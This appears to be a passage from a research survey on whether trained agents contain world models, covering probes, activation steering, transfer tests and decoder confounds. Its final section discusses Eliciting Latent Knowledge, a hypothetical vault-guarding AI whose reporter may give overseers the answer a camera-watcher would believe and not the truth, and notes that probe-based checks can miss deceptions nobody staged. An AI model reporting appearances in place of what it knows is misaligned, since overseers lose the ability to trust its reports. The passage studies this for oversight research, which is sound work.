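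Better training data helps a lot. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) trained a much smaller model on scenes in which they had moved and turned nearly every object, and gave its action network an explicit list of object positions. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects or changed tasks, it succeeded 55% of the time on average, compared with 0% to 11% for six earlier models. In an editing test, they shuffled the positions in the list but left the camera images correct, and success on one set of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This shows that the model acts on the positions, but its designers supplied the list, so the test is no evidence that training would have produced one. The list also doesn't include what will happen if the arm pushes something.

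### Language models that act

The evidence for agents built on language models is thinner. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) fits linear probes to agents based on Llama-2-7B, a fairly old model, in two text-based worlds. It also describes steering these agents by adding the difference between their activations on successful and failed runs. This changes the activations directly, but the added direction could lead towards success without representing anything about the agent's world.

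Such edits can change behaviour without changing what the researchers meant to change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures* (2026) examines agents that operate websites and sometimes refer to buttons or links that the page doesn't have. A probe could predict these errors, and pushing the activations along the probe's direction had an effect, but the direction was confounded with the format in which the agent writes its actions.

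A model may also fail to act on information that a probe can find. In one experiment in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B a record of interventions on a system, and a linear decoder recovered much about the system's causes from the model's last layer. In another, the model had to propose the interventions itself and scored 0.163, where 1 is perfect. The second task was noisier and had hidden parts, so the gap between the results is only suggestive.

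### Looking up and working out

Suppose two programs direct taxis in a town with 100 junctions and 200 streets. One has a table with 9,900 entries, which gives the next turn for every combination of starting point and destination. The other has a map and works out the shortest route each time. As long as the streets stay the same, the two programs give identical directions.

If a street closes, deleting it from a map changes every route that used it, whereas in a table of routes someone has to find and rewrite each affected entry. For the same reason, some edits to a trained agent are better evidence than others that it contains something like a map. Taufeeque and colleagues could switch the Sokoban agent to a different move 99.7% of the time by editing the channels that hold only its next move, but that is close to editing the output. The edits by Bush and colleagues are more like deleting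 a street, because they sent the agent down a different route for the rest of the level.

To handle closures too, a table would need a separate set of entries for each combination of open and closed streets. With 200 streets there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10⁶⁰, which is too many for any computer to store. Good performance across enough unforeseen changes is therefore strong practical evidence against a table, although a table remains logically possible. The same reasoning applies to the Sokoban agent, which solves levels it has never seen. A single level with four boxes and 30 open squares has about 700,000 arrangements of boxes and player.

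Most trained networks probably fall somewhere between the table and the map. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the paths of planets. It did this well even for new solar systems, so it had more than a table. The network is not an agent, but the transfer test works the same way. They trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to give the force on each planet. It had much less than Newton's mechanics, because its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the set of solar systems they used.

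In ordinary speech, a visitor who has memorised the way from the hotel to the station knows that route but doesn't know the town. The same description seems about right for programs such as the table program. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* takes a similar view of a program that plays back the next tic-tac-toe position from a list of move sequences. The program predicts perfectly, but the paper considers it unhelpful to call the list a model of the game. People who care about use, as Thobani does, will want evidence that the agent consults its map. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent has a more pressing need to know how far its knowledge extends, which a single score on familiar tasks doesn't show.

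### Is the knowledge in the agent or in the decoder?

A camera image already contains the positions of the objects in it, so a large decoder network trained to read those positions from a robot's activations might be doing all the extraction itself. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* therefore restricts decoders to simple functions. It also calls a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function can't read it from the raw input.

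The second condition is stricter than it looks, because a short run of readings of one quantity usually determines the full state of the system that produces it. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, 2n + 1 readings are usually enough for n variables. If three quantities in a house affect one another, seven consecutive thermometer readings will usually determine all three. Someone who decodes the three quantities from a network that received those readings may only be recovering what was already in the input. This is why it matters that Bush and colleagues compared their probes with probes on the raw board, and that Wijmans and colleagues used an untrained network for comparison.

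The problem is harder for knowledge about what actions do. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether a robot's activations can predict a physical quantity after a sequence of actions it might take. Such predictions would be much closer to a world model than predictions of what the robot is about to do anyway. Their prediction is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights that depend on the actions. On a version of OpenVLA, these linear probes were competitive with far more flexible ones.

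But suppose a cart at position x moves at speed u for two seconds and ends up at x + 2u. If the activations are just x and 1, multiplying them by the weights 1 and 2u and adding the results gives x + 2u, which is always right. The activations encode only the cart's position, and the effect of moving it is entirely in the weights that the researchers fitted. Jeong and colleagues also steered the robot by shifting its activations, which helps because steering works only if the robot responds to the shift.

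An advantage of the betting procedure of Richens and colleagues is that it can't bring in facts about a particular room, because it works the same way for every agent. But the probabilities it produces may not be stored anywhere in the network.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

In Sokoban, researchers can check a probe against the board. The problem is harder when a system has information that people can't check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the people watching still see a diamond. The system may have worked out what happened, and the viewers want the system to tell them.

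The obvious method is to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions about the vault, on cases where people know the answer. But a reporter that translates what the system has worked out would do no better in training than one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe, because the two agree in every case that people can label correctly. They disagree when the cameras are wrong, which is when the answer matters. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that need more computation, and described how each could fail.

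The theorems about memory and regret partly address this by giving conditions under which the information must be there. Suppose the guard's tasks include moving the diamond to another vault next week. The best action then depends on whether the diamond is really there, so a guard that does well on such tasks must store that information somewhere. If its only task is to keep today's picture looking right, the diamond and the photograph require the same actions. The theorems then allow a memory that does not distinguish them, so the guard may have no information about the difference to report.

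These results don't show where in the network the difference is stored or how it is encoded. Nayebi proves that two agents with regret close to zero and no wasted memory must divide situations in the same way, apart from an invertible recoding. So a distinction found in one agent is worth looking for in another, though the two may encode it very differently. The divisions also don't have to match human ones. "The diamond is in the vault" might correspond to hundreds of separate memory states, and a new kind of theft might produce a state that nobody has labelled.

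Betting doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Someone could offer the guard a choice between a lottery with known odds and a bet that the diamond is there. Its choice would reveal how likely it thinks the diamond is to be there, if it is good at bets whose outcome depends on the diamond's actual location. But if the trainers settle the bets during training by looking at the camera, they will train a system that is good at betting on what the camera shows.

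The three tests have the same problem. A probe fitted to labelled cases might detect whether the camera shows a diamond rather than whether the diamond is there, and editing activations along the probe's direction could still change what the system does. Researchers can stage thefts in which they know the diamond is gone but the cameras still show it, then check whether the probe's output matches the camera image or the truth. This would catch a faulty probe only if it fails on the kinds of deception the researchers thought to stage.
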